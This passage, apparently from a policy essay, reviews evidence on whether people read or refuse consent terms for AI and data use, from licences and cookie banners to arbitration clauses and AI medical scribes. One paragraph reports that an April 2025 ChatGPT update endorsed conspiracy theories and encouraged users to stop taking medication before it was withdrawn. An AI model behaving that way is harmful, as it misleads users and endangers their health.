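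People in an experiment also know that someone is studying them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, came closer to ordinary behaviour by using the browsing records of American households that had agreed to let a research company log every page they visited. To test the theory that a few careful readers protect everyone else, they counted how many software shoppers opened the licence agreement. The final version covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

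The 2009 version counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for more than a second as having read it, which would tend to overstate readership. The result hardly changed across several definitions of a shopper, from someone who viewed two pages to someone who started to pay. However, the researchers left out companies that made customers click "I agree" beside the licence, so the figure describes only people who had to go looking for the terms. The 2009 version also used data from a single month, January 2007.

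Reading rates vary with the setting. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, found estimates from under 1% to roughly 20% for the share of people who open terms and privacy policies. The software shoppers are at the bottom of that range, and the NameDrop participants are slightly above the top.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, again using browsing records, found that shoppers were hardly more likely to open a licence agreement when it was more prominent. The few who read one were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. A conspicuous link may therefore be enough for an American court to enforce the terms, even if it leaves customers no better informed.

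The timing of a link to the rules may matter more than its prominence. *The T&Cs lie over half of people tell* (2024) describes an experiment by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, on a simulated social media platform. When a link to the platform's rules appeared at sign-up, 3% of participants opened it. Renaming the rules "Dos and Don'ts" or adding a message about their importance made no significant difference at that stage. A prompt shown while people scrolled through posts raised the figure to between 7% and 9%. The prompts did not change how often people reported or reposted material that broke the rules.

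### Whether the experiments exaggerate

A student joining an imaginary network has little reason to read its terms. The participants in the follow-up knew they were evaluating a site before its launch, and they had been told in the invitation that their accounts could be deleted afterwards. They may also have assumed, correctly, that no court would enforce a clause letting a website take a kidney. Accepting such a clause doesn't show that people would overlook one that could hurt them.

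People over 50 in the older sample skipped the policy slightly more often than students did, so the skipping was not limited to students. The absurd clauses may have affected what people noticed and accepted, but they would not have changed how many people skipped the policy or how long they spent reading, because most people never reached those clauses. Bakos and colleagues studied shoppers choosing real products under ordinary terms, with no planted clauses, and these shoppers opened the documents far less often than the NameDrop participants did.

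The low stakes in these studies are harder to dismiss, because nobody was waiting for a mortgage or a diagnosis. People may read more when they see more reason to. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which they may have trusted less. Older and richer shoppers also opened licences more often, but few shoppers read them even in the most suspicious groups.

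Svirsky (2025) measured people's behaviour, rather than their opinions, when the privacy of their own Facebook profiles was at stake. Participants were willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to keep their profiles private. Yet when they had to click to learn whether a choice would expose their profile, 56% did not click, and only 40% kept it private. Many took a 50-cent bonus without checking. Some people seem to prefer not to know, and a long document cannot be the reason here, since finding out took a single click.

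People who accept a consent clause may still care about their privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment on the apparent gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to disclose information. Cofone attributes the seemingly inconsistent choices to uncertainty about the risk. A blanket clause doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so a patient who signs one may still object strongly to some of the uses it covers.

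Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to read the terms. A couple choosing a mortgage might spend an evening on them, but someone arriving at a hospital in pain probably won't read the form. A patient at a reception desk can ask questions, and a website visitor usually can't, but the receptionist may not know which AI systems the hospital uses. The online studies are good evidence of how people treat terms on a screen, but weaker evidence of how they respond when someone explains the terms in person.

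### The cost of reading everything

Not reading can be a sensible decision. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. They took the policies of 75 popular websites, whose median length was about 2,500 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That gave ten minutes a policy. They then estimated from web traffic data that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

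1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

This comes to about 40 minutes a day, more than half the time that people then spent online. For comparison, American taxpayers spent an average of about 26 hours on their federal income tax returns in 2000. The estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours a year, depending on the policy length and number of website visits assumed. Skimming would still take 154 hours, based on a separate test that timed people looking for one piece of information in a policy.

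McDonald and Cranor put the national cost of reading privacy policies at $781 billion a year. That figure is less certain than their estimate of the hours, because roughly four-fifths of it comes from time at work, which they value at twice the average wage. The whole calculation also uses web traffic from 2008. They estimated what reading would cost without observing people trying to do it.

The result is a strong argument against expecting people to read everything, but a weaker one against expecting them to read AI clauses. Most people have one or two banks and deal with only a few hospitals. Ten minutes of reading is not much for an account that someone may keep for twenty years. But it is hard to know which terms to read in those ten minutes, because an important AI clause looks like all the other terms and may well arrive with them.

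AI might reduce the effort of reading and understanding terms. A customer can now paste a bank's terms into a chatbot and ask whether the bank uses software to set credit limits. This takes seconds, and it could help with legal language as well as length. It may matter a good deal to people who already want to know, because Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding the terms, not finding them.

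But the customer still has to think to ask, and most of Svirsky's participants wouldn't click once to learn about a risk they cared about. The customer also has to trust the chatbot's answer or check it against the terms. And a summary cannot supply facts that a blanket clause leaves out.

### Shorter and plainer notices

A common proposal is to write better notices. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* with a survey on risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people would want to know who will see their answers. The survey's stated purpose was to support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of several versions of the same privacy policy, which differed in how closely they followed recommended practices such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable typeface. A control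 group saw a blank screen.

The simpler versions had little or no effect on what respondents understood, what rights they expected to have or how willing they were to share personal information. Chilton said the policy told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Respondents were nevertheless pleased with it, and so was the control group that had seen nothing, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

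Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails. He and Chilton feared that readers would distrust a result that agreed with it, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. This gives readers less reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis afterwards. The experiment measured people's survey answers about the policy and whether they actually chose to reveal sensitive information. But people who have started a survey may just want to finish it, and the experiment tested only one kind of notice. The Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier research in which better presentation did improve consumers' understanding of contract terms.

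Showing people a short text can get more attention than linking to it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which some participants saw a checkbox with a link to a privacy statement, and almost 80% of them ticked the box without opening the link. Others saw the 451-word statement itself and looked at it for close to a minute. Reading it at an average speed would take nearly two minutes, so they probably skimmed it, but that is still much better than not looking at it at all. A hospital could easily print three sentences about an AI scribe on the page a patient signs.

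People who read a policy closely may still not understand what they have agreed to. The University of Chicago Law School also describes a survey experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler, in which 1,441 American users of email and social media read extracts from real privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some saw older wording that critics had found too vague to explain these practices, and others saw newer, explicit wording. The respondents appeared to read closely, but the difference in wording had no measurable effect. Many thought they had authorised practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they had read only the vague version.

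Strahilevitz suggests that lawyers concentrate on the words, while other people also rely on their experience of how companies behave. If he is right, a vague AI clause could make people feel bound by something they never agreed to. People who believe they signed away their right to object may not complain about an automated decision, even where the law allows them to. This remains a guess, because the study covered what people believed about their consent but not what they did next.

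In medical consent, too, getting people more engaged may not improve their decisions. Slides from *Putting Disclosures to the Test*, a 2016 FTC workshop on disclosure research, summarise work by Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University on a consent form designed around patients' needs. The form made people considerably more engaged, but she found no differences in the factors critical to their decisions. Krishnamurti also questioned the reliability of participants from an online crowd-work platform.

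### Consent forms in AI clinical trials

Clinical trials should show written consent at its best, because an ethics committee normally reviews the form and people can usually ask questions before they join. Li (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent forms of 114 trials involving AI, all available through the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025.

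Only 16 of the forms, or 14%, were both brief and readable. A form counted as brief if it had fewer than 15,000 characters, which takes about ten minutes to read. It counted as readable if it scored below 13 on the SMOG index, which estimates the education a text requires from how many long words it uses. A score of 13 corresponds roughly to the start of college. Most forms were short enough but too difficult, and forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

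About 58% of the forms did not disclose the type of AI or its intended use, and 18% mentioned no risks. Only 30% of the trials' public registry entries omitted the type of AI, so some research teams had described their AI in the registry but not in the form they gave participants. Thirteen forms included a picture or diagram, but only one of those explained what the AI did.

Every form stated that participants could withdraw, but 45% did not explain what would happen to their data if they did, which makes the right to withdraw less useful. Another 25% said that the researchers would keep using data they had already collected. Four forms let participants choose what would happen to their data.

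Li examined consent forms and did not test whether participants understood the trials. A researcher may have explained in person what the form left out, and the versions on the registry may differ from the ones that participants signed. But the study does show that many people could not have learned the most basic fact about the AI from reading the form.

The two standards also show that a simple form can still be inadequate. A blanket clause is short and uses easy words, but it would belong with the 58% of forms that leave out what the AI is or what it is for. An organisation that responds to complaints about long forms by cutting detail can make its consent form more readable but less informative.

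### How design changes the answer

Cookie banners give the best evidence on refusal, because websites ask millions of people the same kind of question in different ways. Cookies are small files that let websites and advertisers recognise a browser. People sound fairly decisive when they describe their own habits. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of plain-language banners, cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 24% said they accepted all cookies, 21% rejected all of them and 33% customised their choices. About three-quarters found the banners annoying.

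*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three field experiments that varied the position, wording and choices of a consent banner shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. According to the summary in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023), between 4% and 42% of visitors responded to the banner, depending on its design, and between 67% and 83% of those who responded gave consent. A website that reported only the consent rate among those who responded would make its visitors look far more willing than they were, since most did not respond.

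The option to refuse also has to be visible. Kraft and colleagues describe an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues in which 40 Americans responded to eight banner designs. The consent rate averaged 55% overall, but was 77% when the banner had no button to refuse immediately. The sample was small, but later work suggests the same effect.

In a much larger experiment, *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin followed Americans as they browsed thousands of websites over a week. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them one of six banners at random and carried out their choices where it could. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Lin reports that when shown a neutral banner, 65% accepted all cookies on websites the researchers chose and 61% did on sites they visited of their own accord. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click reduced refusals by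 17.8 percentage points on the first group of sites and 9.4 on the second. Changes of colour and order had effects of at most 3.8 points.

Manipulative design therefore explains only part of the low refusal rate. Most people in this experiment accepted cookies even when all the options were in plain view. Defenders of consent can fairly say that many users don't mind cookies or want the features that depend on them. However, the participants had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, so people with strong feelings about privacy may have stayed away. The researchers found similar privacy attitudes in separate American and European samples, but that comparison relied on survey answers.

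In the same experiment, closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response during ordinary browsing, after accepting everything. But 52% of participants wrongly believed that closing it meant rejecting cookies, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. A bank that treats continued use of an account as agreement to AI could also be mistaking silence for consent. Some customers may have ignored the notice because they thought nothing would happen unless they said yes.

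The results give less support to the idea that frequent requests wear people down. The researchers showed half the participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in their choices. Solove's concern about consent fatigue may still be right over longer periods. People have been clicking on cookie banners for years, and a one-week study may not reveal a change that has already happened.

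Repeated requests take time, though. Participants spent about seven seconds on each banner, which Lin values at roughly $4 a week for a user who sees one on every site. The researchers estimate that people would gain most from setting a preference once in their browser, and 62% of participants said they preferred that to answering each site separately. The estimate depends on valuing people's time at their hourly wage, but the preference seems reasonable.

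This is some support for letting people make one general decision instead of many specific ones. If people would rather decide about cookies once, they might feel the same about AI in a hospital. But a browser setting lets users choose the general rule, including a general refusal, and change it later, while a blanket clause asks people to sign a rule the organisation has already chosen.

### Apple's tracking prompt

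The clearest case of mass refusal began in April 2021, when Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency. Until then, an iPhone app could track its user across other companies' apps unless the user found a setting and turned tracking off. Apple now required each app to ask first, through a standard prompt asking whether to allow it to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites", with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse.

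Kraft and colleagues measured the effect with data on billions of advertising slots in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, the share stayed at around 94%. The average fall across the 19 countries was 46 percentage points, and the smallest, in Indonesia, was 24.

On the last day of the study, 31 March 2022, adults generated 93% of the American traffic, and Apple did not allow apps to track children. Of the adult traffic, 54% came from people who had not switched off all tracking requests in their settings. Apps asked for permission in 93% of those cases, and people agreed in 36% of them. Multiplying the four figures gives the share that remained trackable:

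0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Before Apple made apps ask users for permission to track them, people who had switched tracking off accounted for only 21% of adult traffic. Once apps had to ask, 64% of those who saw the question refused, and many others blocked the question altogether. The low opt-out rate had mostly reflected how few people looked for the setting, rather than how many were content to be tracked.

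These are records of behaviour, but they count advertising slots instead of people, so heavy phone users carry more weight. By the study's estimate, the change reduced publishers' advertising revenue from American Apple users by about a fifth. Koschella, one of the three authors, is also chief executive of the advertising technology company Kayzen, and the industry had a financial interest in showing that the change was costly. That interest gives little reason to doubt that refusal was widespread.

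Later figures suggest that people have become somewhat more willing to agree. Adjust (2025), a company that measures mobile advertising, found that 35% of users who saw the prompt accepted it in the second quarter of 2025, up from 34.5% a year earlier. AppsFlyer (2025), a competitor, describes a steady rise. Advanced Television's *Data* (2025) reports AppsFlyer's figure as 50%, which still leaves half of users not consenting. Both companies sell services to advertisers and may count users differently.

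Most people refused Apple's request, while most people in the cookie experiment accepted a neutral banner. This may be partly because the samples differ and because cookies can make a website work better. The wording of these similar requests probably matters too. "Accept all cookies" describes a technical feature, whereas Apple asks people whether a company may track them.

Apple's prompt may also not be a neutral measure of what people want, because Apple writes the question for its competitors and so has a reason to make refusal attractive. *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) points out that Apple uses a different request for personalised advertising in its own apps. *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (University of Hamburg, 2025) reports that France fined Apple €150 million because its policy systematically disadvantaged other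 businesses, and that Germany's competition authority was also investigating.

Apple's tracking prompt succeeded largely because Apple controlled what happened after a refusal. If the user said no, Apple withheld the identifier that apps used for tracking, so the app could not simply ignore the answer. But Kollnig and colleagues, cited by Kraft and colleagues, found that many apps could still collect other device information and use it to track groups of users or try to recognise individuals.

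A hospital or bank could easily copy the wording and placement of Apple's prompt. A tablet at the reception desk might display "Allow an AI program to record this visit and draft your doctor's notes?" with two equally large buttons. The enforcement would be harder to copy, because Apple was a third party between the user and the app, whereas the hospital runs the system itself and the patient has to rely on the hospital to switch it off.

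## Whether refusals and complaints change the system

A hospital may switch off an AI scribe for a patient who refuses it but leave it running in every other room. The refusal contributes to oversight only if, together with other people's refusals and complaints, it leads the hospital to fix or withdraw the software. That could happen because the hospital loses patients, learns of a fault, or fears being sued.

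### Whether a careful few protect everyone

Economists have argued that consent can discipline companies even when hardly anyone reads the terms. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) argues that shoppers who compare prices and terms can protect those who don't. A company selling to the mass market usually can't afford to work out which customers are careful, or to write a separate contract for them. If enough careful customers would leave over a bad term, the company does better to drop it for everyone. Lawyers call these customers the "informed minority". Bakos and colleagues find similar reasoning in the American case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), where the judge enforced a software licence partly on the ground that competition among sellers protects consumers.

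The size of minority required depends on how much the clause is worth to the company. As an illustration, suppose a bank earns *m* a year from each customer, and an extra *g* from each one if its terms include a one-sided AI clause. A share *s* of customers read the clause and leave because of it. For each customer it started with, the bank then earns:

With the clause: (1 − *s*)(*m* + *g*)

Without the clause: *m*

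The bank does better without the clause when *m* is greater than (1 − *s*)(*m* + *g*), which rearranges to:

*s* > *g* / (*m* + *g*)

If *m* is $50 and *g* is $1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so two readers in every hundred customers could protect the other ninety-eight. Schwartz and Wilde mention a US senator who thought that 10% of borrowers could police the credit market, and a national commission that wanted between a third and a half to know their interest rates, but neither justified these higher figures.

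Only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened a licence. Even if all of them had left, they would have been only a twentieth to a tenth of the 2% threshold. If two customers in a thousand left, the bank in the illustration would drop a clause only if it was worth less than about ten cents per customer.

Bakos and colleagues set a higher threshold for software. They estimated that generous licence terms cost a seller about 20% of the product's price, using the price of a year's maintenance and support as a rough guide. On that assumption, about a fifth of buyers would have to read the licence and refuse to buy on bad terms. Giving up an AI clause may cost a seller less than a year of technical support, so 2% is a more favourable test of the argument.

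Reading rates in some other settings are well above 2%, but readers also have to leave if the company is to lose customers over its terms. One-sided terms did not deter the few readers in Marotta-Wurgler's study. The share who read and leave could therefore be close to zero even where many people read, especially at a bank, where leaving is difficult.

The argument also depends on careful customers wanting what other customers want. Schwartz and Wilde saw no evidence that the two groups' preferences differed widely, though they noted that poorer customers may accept more risk for a lower price and often shop in separate markets. The difference could be larger with AI. A customer with a long credit history may read the terms closely and see nothing wrong with a scoring model that misjudges recent immigrants.

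An opt-out can weaken the protection further, because it lets the company treat objectors separately. If the bank lets customers switch off the AI clause, it keeps the $50 from each objector and still earns the extra $1 from everyone else. The 2% who would have left now stay, so the bank has no reason to drop the clause. The opt-out helps the people who use it, but it removes the pressure on the bank that would have helped other customers too. Refusals still matter if serving objectors separately is expensive. A lender would hardly notice a few requests for a human loan officer, but requests from half its applicants could wipe out what it saves by using the software.

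### Large buyers, journalists and rating sites

A few well-placed people who read the terms can sometimes change a system when a scattered minority cannot. A hospital group buying an AI scribe for 5,000 doctors can have lawyers review the contract, and the vendor loses a lot of business if the group refuses it. This protects patients when the hospital shares their interests, such as in accurate notes, but protects them less when those interests diverge, for example if the vendor offers the hospital a discount in return for being allowed to keep the recordings.

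Journalists can reach many customers at once. Bakos and colleagues describe how, in February 2009, a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage. Major news outlets covered the story, and Facebook reversed the change. Almost none of its users had to read the terms for this to happen. But reporters have little reason to examine the terms of a regional bank or a small recruitment company.

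Customers could also rely on rating sites to check terms for them. Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers used 25 popular consumer and technology sites this way. About 16% of the shoppers visited at least one of the sites during the month, but only three of 148,552 shopping sessions included a page about licence terms.

Those figures date from 2007, and AI may since have made terms easier to read. *TermSight* (2025) describes an AI tool that helps people find and interpret the important parts of a service contract, and reports encouraging results from a study of 20 users. If many people used such tools, the informed minority could grow. Changing what courts enforce might help more. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that companies could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first.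 A bank that wanted to enforce a surprising AI clause would then have to draw attention to it.

### What an operator can learn from a refusal

People usually refuse an AI system before using it, so their refusal can't be a reaction to an undiscovered fault and isn't evidence of one.

A made-up example shows this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI scribe, and 100 of the scribes have a serious hidden fault. Before anyone says anything, the chance that a given hospital's scribe is faulty is 10%. Each hospital asks one patient for permission to record, and a fifth of the patients refuse. Since the fault is hidden, it makes no difference to their answers. There are 20 refusals at hospitals with faulty scribes and 180 at hospitals with sound ones:

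20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

The refusals have not changed the estimate. Now suppose that every hospital records one patient and lets them read the note afterwards. Patients complain in 30% of cases when the scribe is faulty and in 10% when it is sound, because some people misremember the visit or dislike what the doctor wrote. That gives 30 complaints about faulty scribes and 90 about sound ones:

30 / (30 + 90) = 25%

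If a complaint is three times as likely when the scribe is faulty, one complaint raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. A second independent complaint at the same hospital would raise it to 50%, and a third to 75%. A thousand refusals in advance would leave it at 10%. The complaints have to be independent because, if three patients repeat the same story from the local news, the second and third add little to the first.

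A hospital can learn more from refusals based on a patient's own experience than from those prompted by news reports. A returning patient might refuse an AI scribe because the last note listed the wrong drug, but the hospital will miss that complaint unless someone asks for the reason. If a newspaper reports that one brand of scribe invents symptoms, more patients will refuse at hospitals that use it, but those hospitals could learn about the fault from the same report.

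Defenders of consent can also point out that an operator may need to know whether people object to its software, even if it works. If most patients refuse to let a flawless AI scribe record their therapy sessions, the hospital learns that they object to recording, which is a good reason to stop using the scribe in therapy. The hospital can't learn this from a blanket clause signed at admission, because the clause gives patients nothing specific to refuse.

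### Combining complaints

Complaints can also reveal unfairness that no single case shows. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups that a system harms unusually often, using only people's reports and the make-up of the population it serves.

The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Suppose women under 35 make up 10% of a lender's applicants but file 17.5% of the reports of unfair rejection. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75, which may be partly because they report more readily. If they file at most 25% more reports per actual harm than the average applicant, the lender is harming them at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The calculation is repeated as each report arrives, with a correction for testing many groups at once.

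Dai and colleagues replayed real reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. One version of their test identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. They also used real American mortgage decisions from 2019 to simulate complaints from rejected applicants, looking for groups in which lenders rejected financially healthy applicants unusually often. At its most sensitive setting, the same version of the test needed an average of roughly 400 to 640 complaints to flag a group. The groups it flagged faced such rejections 65% to 70% more often than average.

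The test worked reasonably well even when the simulated complaints came mostly from applicants in poor financial health. A faster version was less reliable in that situation, and at one setting the groups it flagged first were on average only 5% worse off than the whole pool. The favourable simulation also relied on a generous assumption that nine in ten rejected applicants with healthy finances would report. If one in a hundred did, the pattern would appear only after many more rejections. The method also requires figures on who applied. US mortgage lenders have to supply these, but employers seldom publish similar figures on job applicants.

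A low number of complaints is hard to interpret. New York City has received very few under its law on automated hiring tools, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

Someone also has to add up the complaints and act on them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this happened without a formal system for reporting faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, which had missed the problem before release, withdrew the update about a week later.

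The fault affected almost everyone, and posts about it were funny or alarming, which helped news of it spread. A credit model that misjudges self-employed widows would attract less attention. For less noticeable faults, people need somewhere to report them and an organisation that looks for patterns in the reports.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, received a record 5.6 million complaints in 2025, according to *Financial Institutions Use Forced Arbitration Clauses to Confuse and Prevent Consumers* (Huang, 2026). The CFPB passes complaints to the companies, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that this process deals with complaints one at a time. They know of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by patterns in the database, although academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the same data. US health agencies,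 by contrast, monitor vaccine reports for side effects that occur unusually often, and investigate when they find one.

### The people who complain

Even without a regulator, a few persistent complainers may do more to discipline companies than customers who read contracts carefully. Arbel and Shapira (2020), in *Consumer Activism*, use the term "nudniks" for people who ring to complain, fill in satisfaction surveys, post reviews and file lawsuits. They draw attention to a company's failures after they happen, without anyone needing to have read the contract first. This account seems more realistic than one that relies on careful reading, and it fits the Bayesian example because nudniks react to what a system has done.

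People who complain aren't a representative sample of customers, however. *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik based Activism* (2021), a reply to Arbel and Shapira, opens with people who complain that the music is too loud or the coffee isn't warm enough. A customer who gets the music turned down helps only those who also wanted quiet. A bank that responds to its most persistent callers may fix the chatbot's tone before it fixes errors affecting people who don't have time to call.

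Arbel and Shapira warn in *Theory of the Nudnik* that sellers can use customer data and predictive software to identify likely complainers, then avoid them or placate them before they attract attention. A call centre could send such callers straight to its best staff and leave everyone else with a faulty chatbot. The people most likely to force a change would then have no reason to, as with the bank's opt-out.

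### Consent as a defence

A signature can weaken a later legal complaint. Some claims, including many about recording or the use of personal data, depend on showing that a person did not agree, so a signed clause gives the company a defense. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, describes a similar effect on regulators. Under the American notice-and-choice approach, they can check whether users agreed to a privacy policy instead of deciding whether the practices in it are acceptable. If users agreed, regulators presume that the practices are acceptable.

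Customers have had less success using the same documents against companies. According to Solove, only a handful of people have sued for breach of contract over broken promises in privacy notices, and most of those cases faltered. Courts have never settled whether such a notice is a contract. The threat of enforcement has come mainly from the FTC.

Solove proposes making consent a weaker defence. Under his "murky consent", a click would give a company only a limited licence to use personal data. The company would still have to act loyally, respect people's reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks, and a regulator could declare the consent invalid at any time. A hospital therefore could not answer a complaint about an AI scribe merely by producing the consent form.

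### Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

A document with an AI clause often also limits how the signer can sue. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A class-action waiver stops people from joining in one case. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025), from a law firm that defends companies, describes the usual package as compulsory individual arbitration, a class-action waiver and a term on who pays the arbitration fees.

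The waiver matters most when a system does a little harm to each of many people. Suppose a bank's software wrongly charges 100,000 customers $30 each. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $30, but a class action over $3 million would be worth bringing, and it would treat the charges as a single fault in the system.

The CFPB's 2015 study of arbitration clauses suggests that companies use them chiefly against group claims. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The CFPB's Final Report on Predispute Arbitration* (2015), credit card issuers invoked the clauses in 65% of class actions but in fewer than 1% of individual lawsuits. About 90% of the clauses expressly ruled out class arbitration. Few customers had knowingly accepted this, since more than 75% of those the CFPB surveyed did not know whether they had an arbitration clause, and fewer than 7% of those who had one realised it restricted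 their right to sue.

Very few people pursued claims on their own. Class settlements, by contrast, made about 32 million consumers a year eligible for relief, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Dodd-Frank Study Scrutinizes Arbitration Agreements, Class Action Waivers*. The settlements in the study were worth $2.7 billion, including legal fees and expenses.

Forced arbitration clauses also covered 56.2% of private-sector employees without a union, more than 60 million people, according to a survey cited in Center for Justice & Democracy's *Forced Arbitration Clauses and Class Actions Waivers*. About 24.7 million of them had also given up the right to bring class claims. The centre campaigns against such clauses, and the figures are several years old.

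*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*, a critique of the bureau's study, objects that the bureau had no data on settlements reached during arbitration, which is how most of these cases end. It also argues that companies sometimes settle weak class actions to avoid the cost of discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

A private settlement with one borrower leaves the lender free to keep using the same model, though the critique may be right that arbitration compensates individuals better than the CFPB's figures suggest. Discovery is expensive, but it is one of the few ways outsiders can obtain a company's records of how its software performed.

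Consumer Finance Monitor's *New study suggests investors place significant value on arbitration clauses* (2026) reports research by a law professor, Tierney, on the controversy over a CFPB rule about arbitration. He concluded that investors appear to value the protection against class actions that arbitration clauses and waivers give companies. The blog belongs to a law firm that acts for the finance industry and welcomed the result. In the earlier illustration's terms, *g* is greater than zero for these clauses, so a company would need to lose some customers before dropping them.

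Lawyers have partly got around the waivers through mass arbitration, in which they file hundreds or thousands of individual claims at once. The fees alone can put pressure on a company to settle. Goodwin reports that the tactic is established in financial services and employment and is beginning to appear in healthcare. Companies have responded by rewriting their terms. The Advocate (2025) describes clauses that let only a small batch of claims proceed at a time, which could delay the rest for years or even decades. The National Law Review reports that a federal appeals court decision in 2025 weakened the threat of these fees.

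### Suing when nobody asked

A legal duty to obtain consent can help people when an organisation ignores it. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written permission before collecting face scans or fingerprints, and lets people sue for fixed sums if a company doesn't. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action under the act over its photo-tagging software. In November 2021 it announced it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

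Facebook also had regulators and public opinion to consider, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Still, the lack of consent gave users a claim they could bring as a group, without first proving that the software was inaccurate or biased. Patients have begun to use recording laws against hospitals in a similar way.

However, these claims concern the failure to ask for consent, so a company can usually prevent new ones by starting to ask. An employer sued for scanning workers' fingerprints can hand out a consent form and keep the same scanner. If the form also contains an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver, the next group of workers may find it harder to sue than the first did.

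## Medicine: intake forms, AI note-taking and AI in clinical decisions

Most evidence on what happens when hospitals ask patients to consent to AI concerns ambient AI scribes, because they record patients' voices and many places require permission to record. Nearly a third of American physician practices use one, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* Hospitals also use AI to read scans, rank patients by urgency and draft replies to their messages, but they have less legal reason to ask for consent to those uses.

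### How hospitals and clinics ask

The simplest way to get consent is a blanket clause in the general treatment form, which patients sign at admission. A clinic can also collect a signature once a year and have the doctor ask aloud before each recording, which gives the patient a chance to say no.

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) reviewed public documents from health care organisations. Their review suggests that doctors most often get consent for AI scribes by asking aloud at the visit, and next most often by using a written form. The companies that sell scribes largely left the matter to the hospitals. Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping consent to a scribe separate from the general treatment form, at least while the technology is changing so quickly.

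Other organisations rely on notices. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compares 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. Australia's health care safety commission allows posters in the waiting room. Two NHS organisations in England give patients leaflets that explain the tool and reassure them that a clinician checks the notes. Such a leaflet creates an opt-out if it also tells patients they can decline. In Canada, Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner wants express written consent, and Alberta's medical regulator advises doctors not to rely on implied consent.

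Doctors within a single country also differ on whether to ask for consent. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 89 (63%) routinely asked for consent. One who did not ask said a scribe was no different from the Dictaphone she had always used for referral letters. Another cited notices on the consulting room doors and desks. The Dictaphone comparison is weakened by the fact that a doctor dictating a letter records only their own words, whereas a scribe also records the patient's.

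Doctors also need a record that they asked. In a pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health, they had to obtain spoken consent and document it in the visit notes (Harvey and colleagues, 2026). Many notes begin from a template, which can include a sentence stating that the patient agreed. That sentence is some evidence of consent if the doctor adds it after asking, but not if the software adds it to every note, whether or not anyone asked.

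### What patients said at NYU Langone

The study by Lawrence and colleagues also has the most useful evidence on wording. At NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York, the researchers watched 18 clinicians use a scribe, including how they asked patients for permission, and interviewed them afterwards. Separately, they surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who reported having had a visit with a scribe. Each patient was paid $30 to answer an hour-long questionnaire through a commercial research app.

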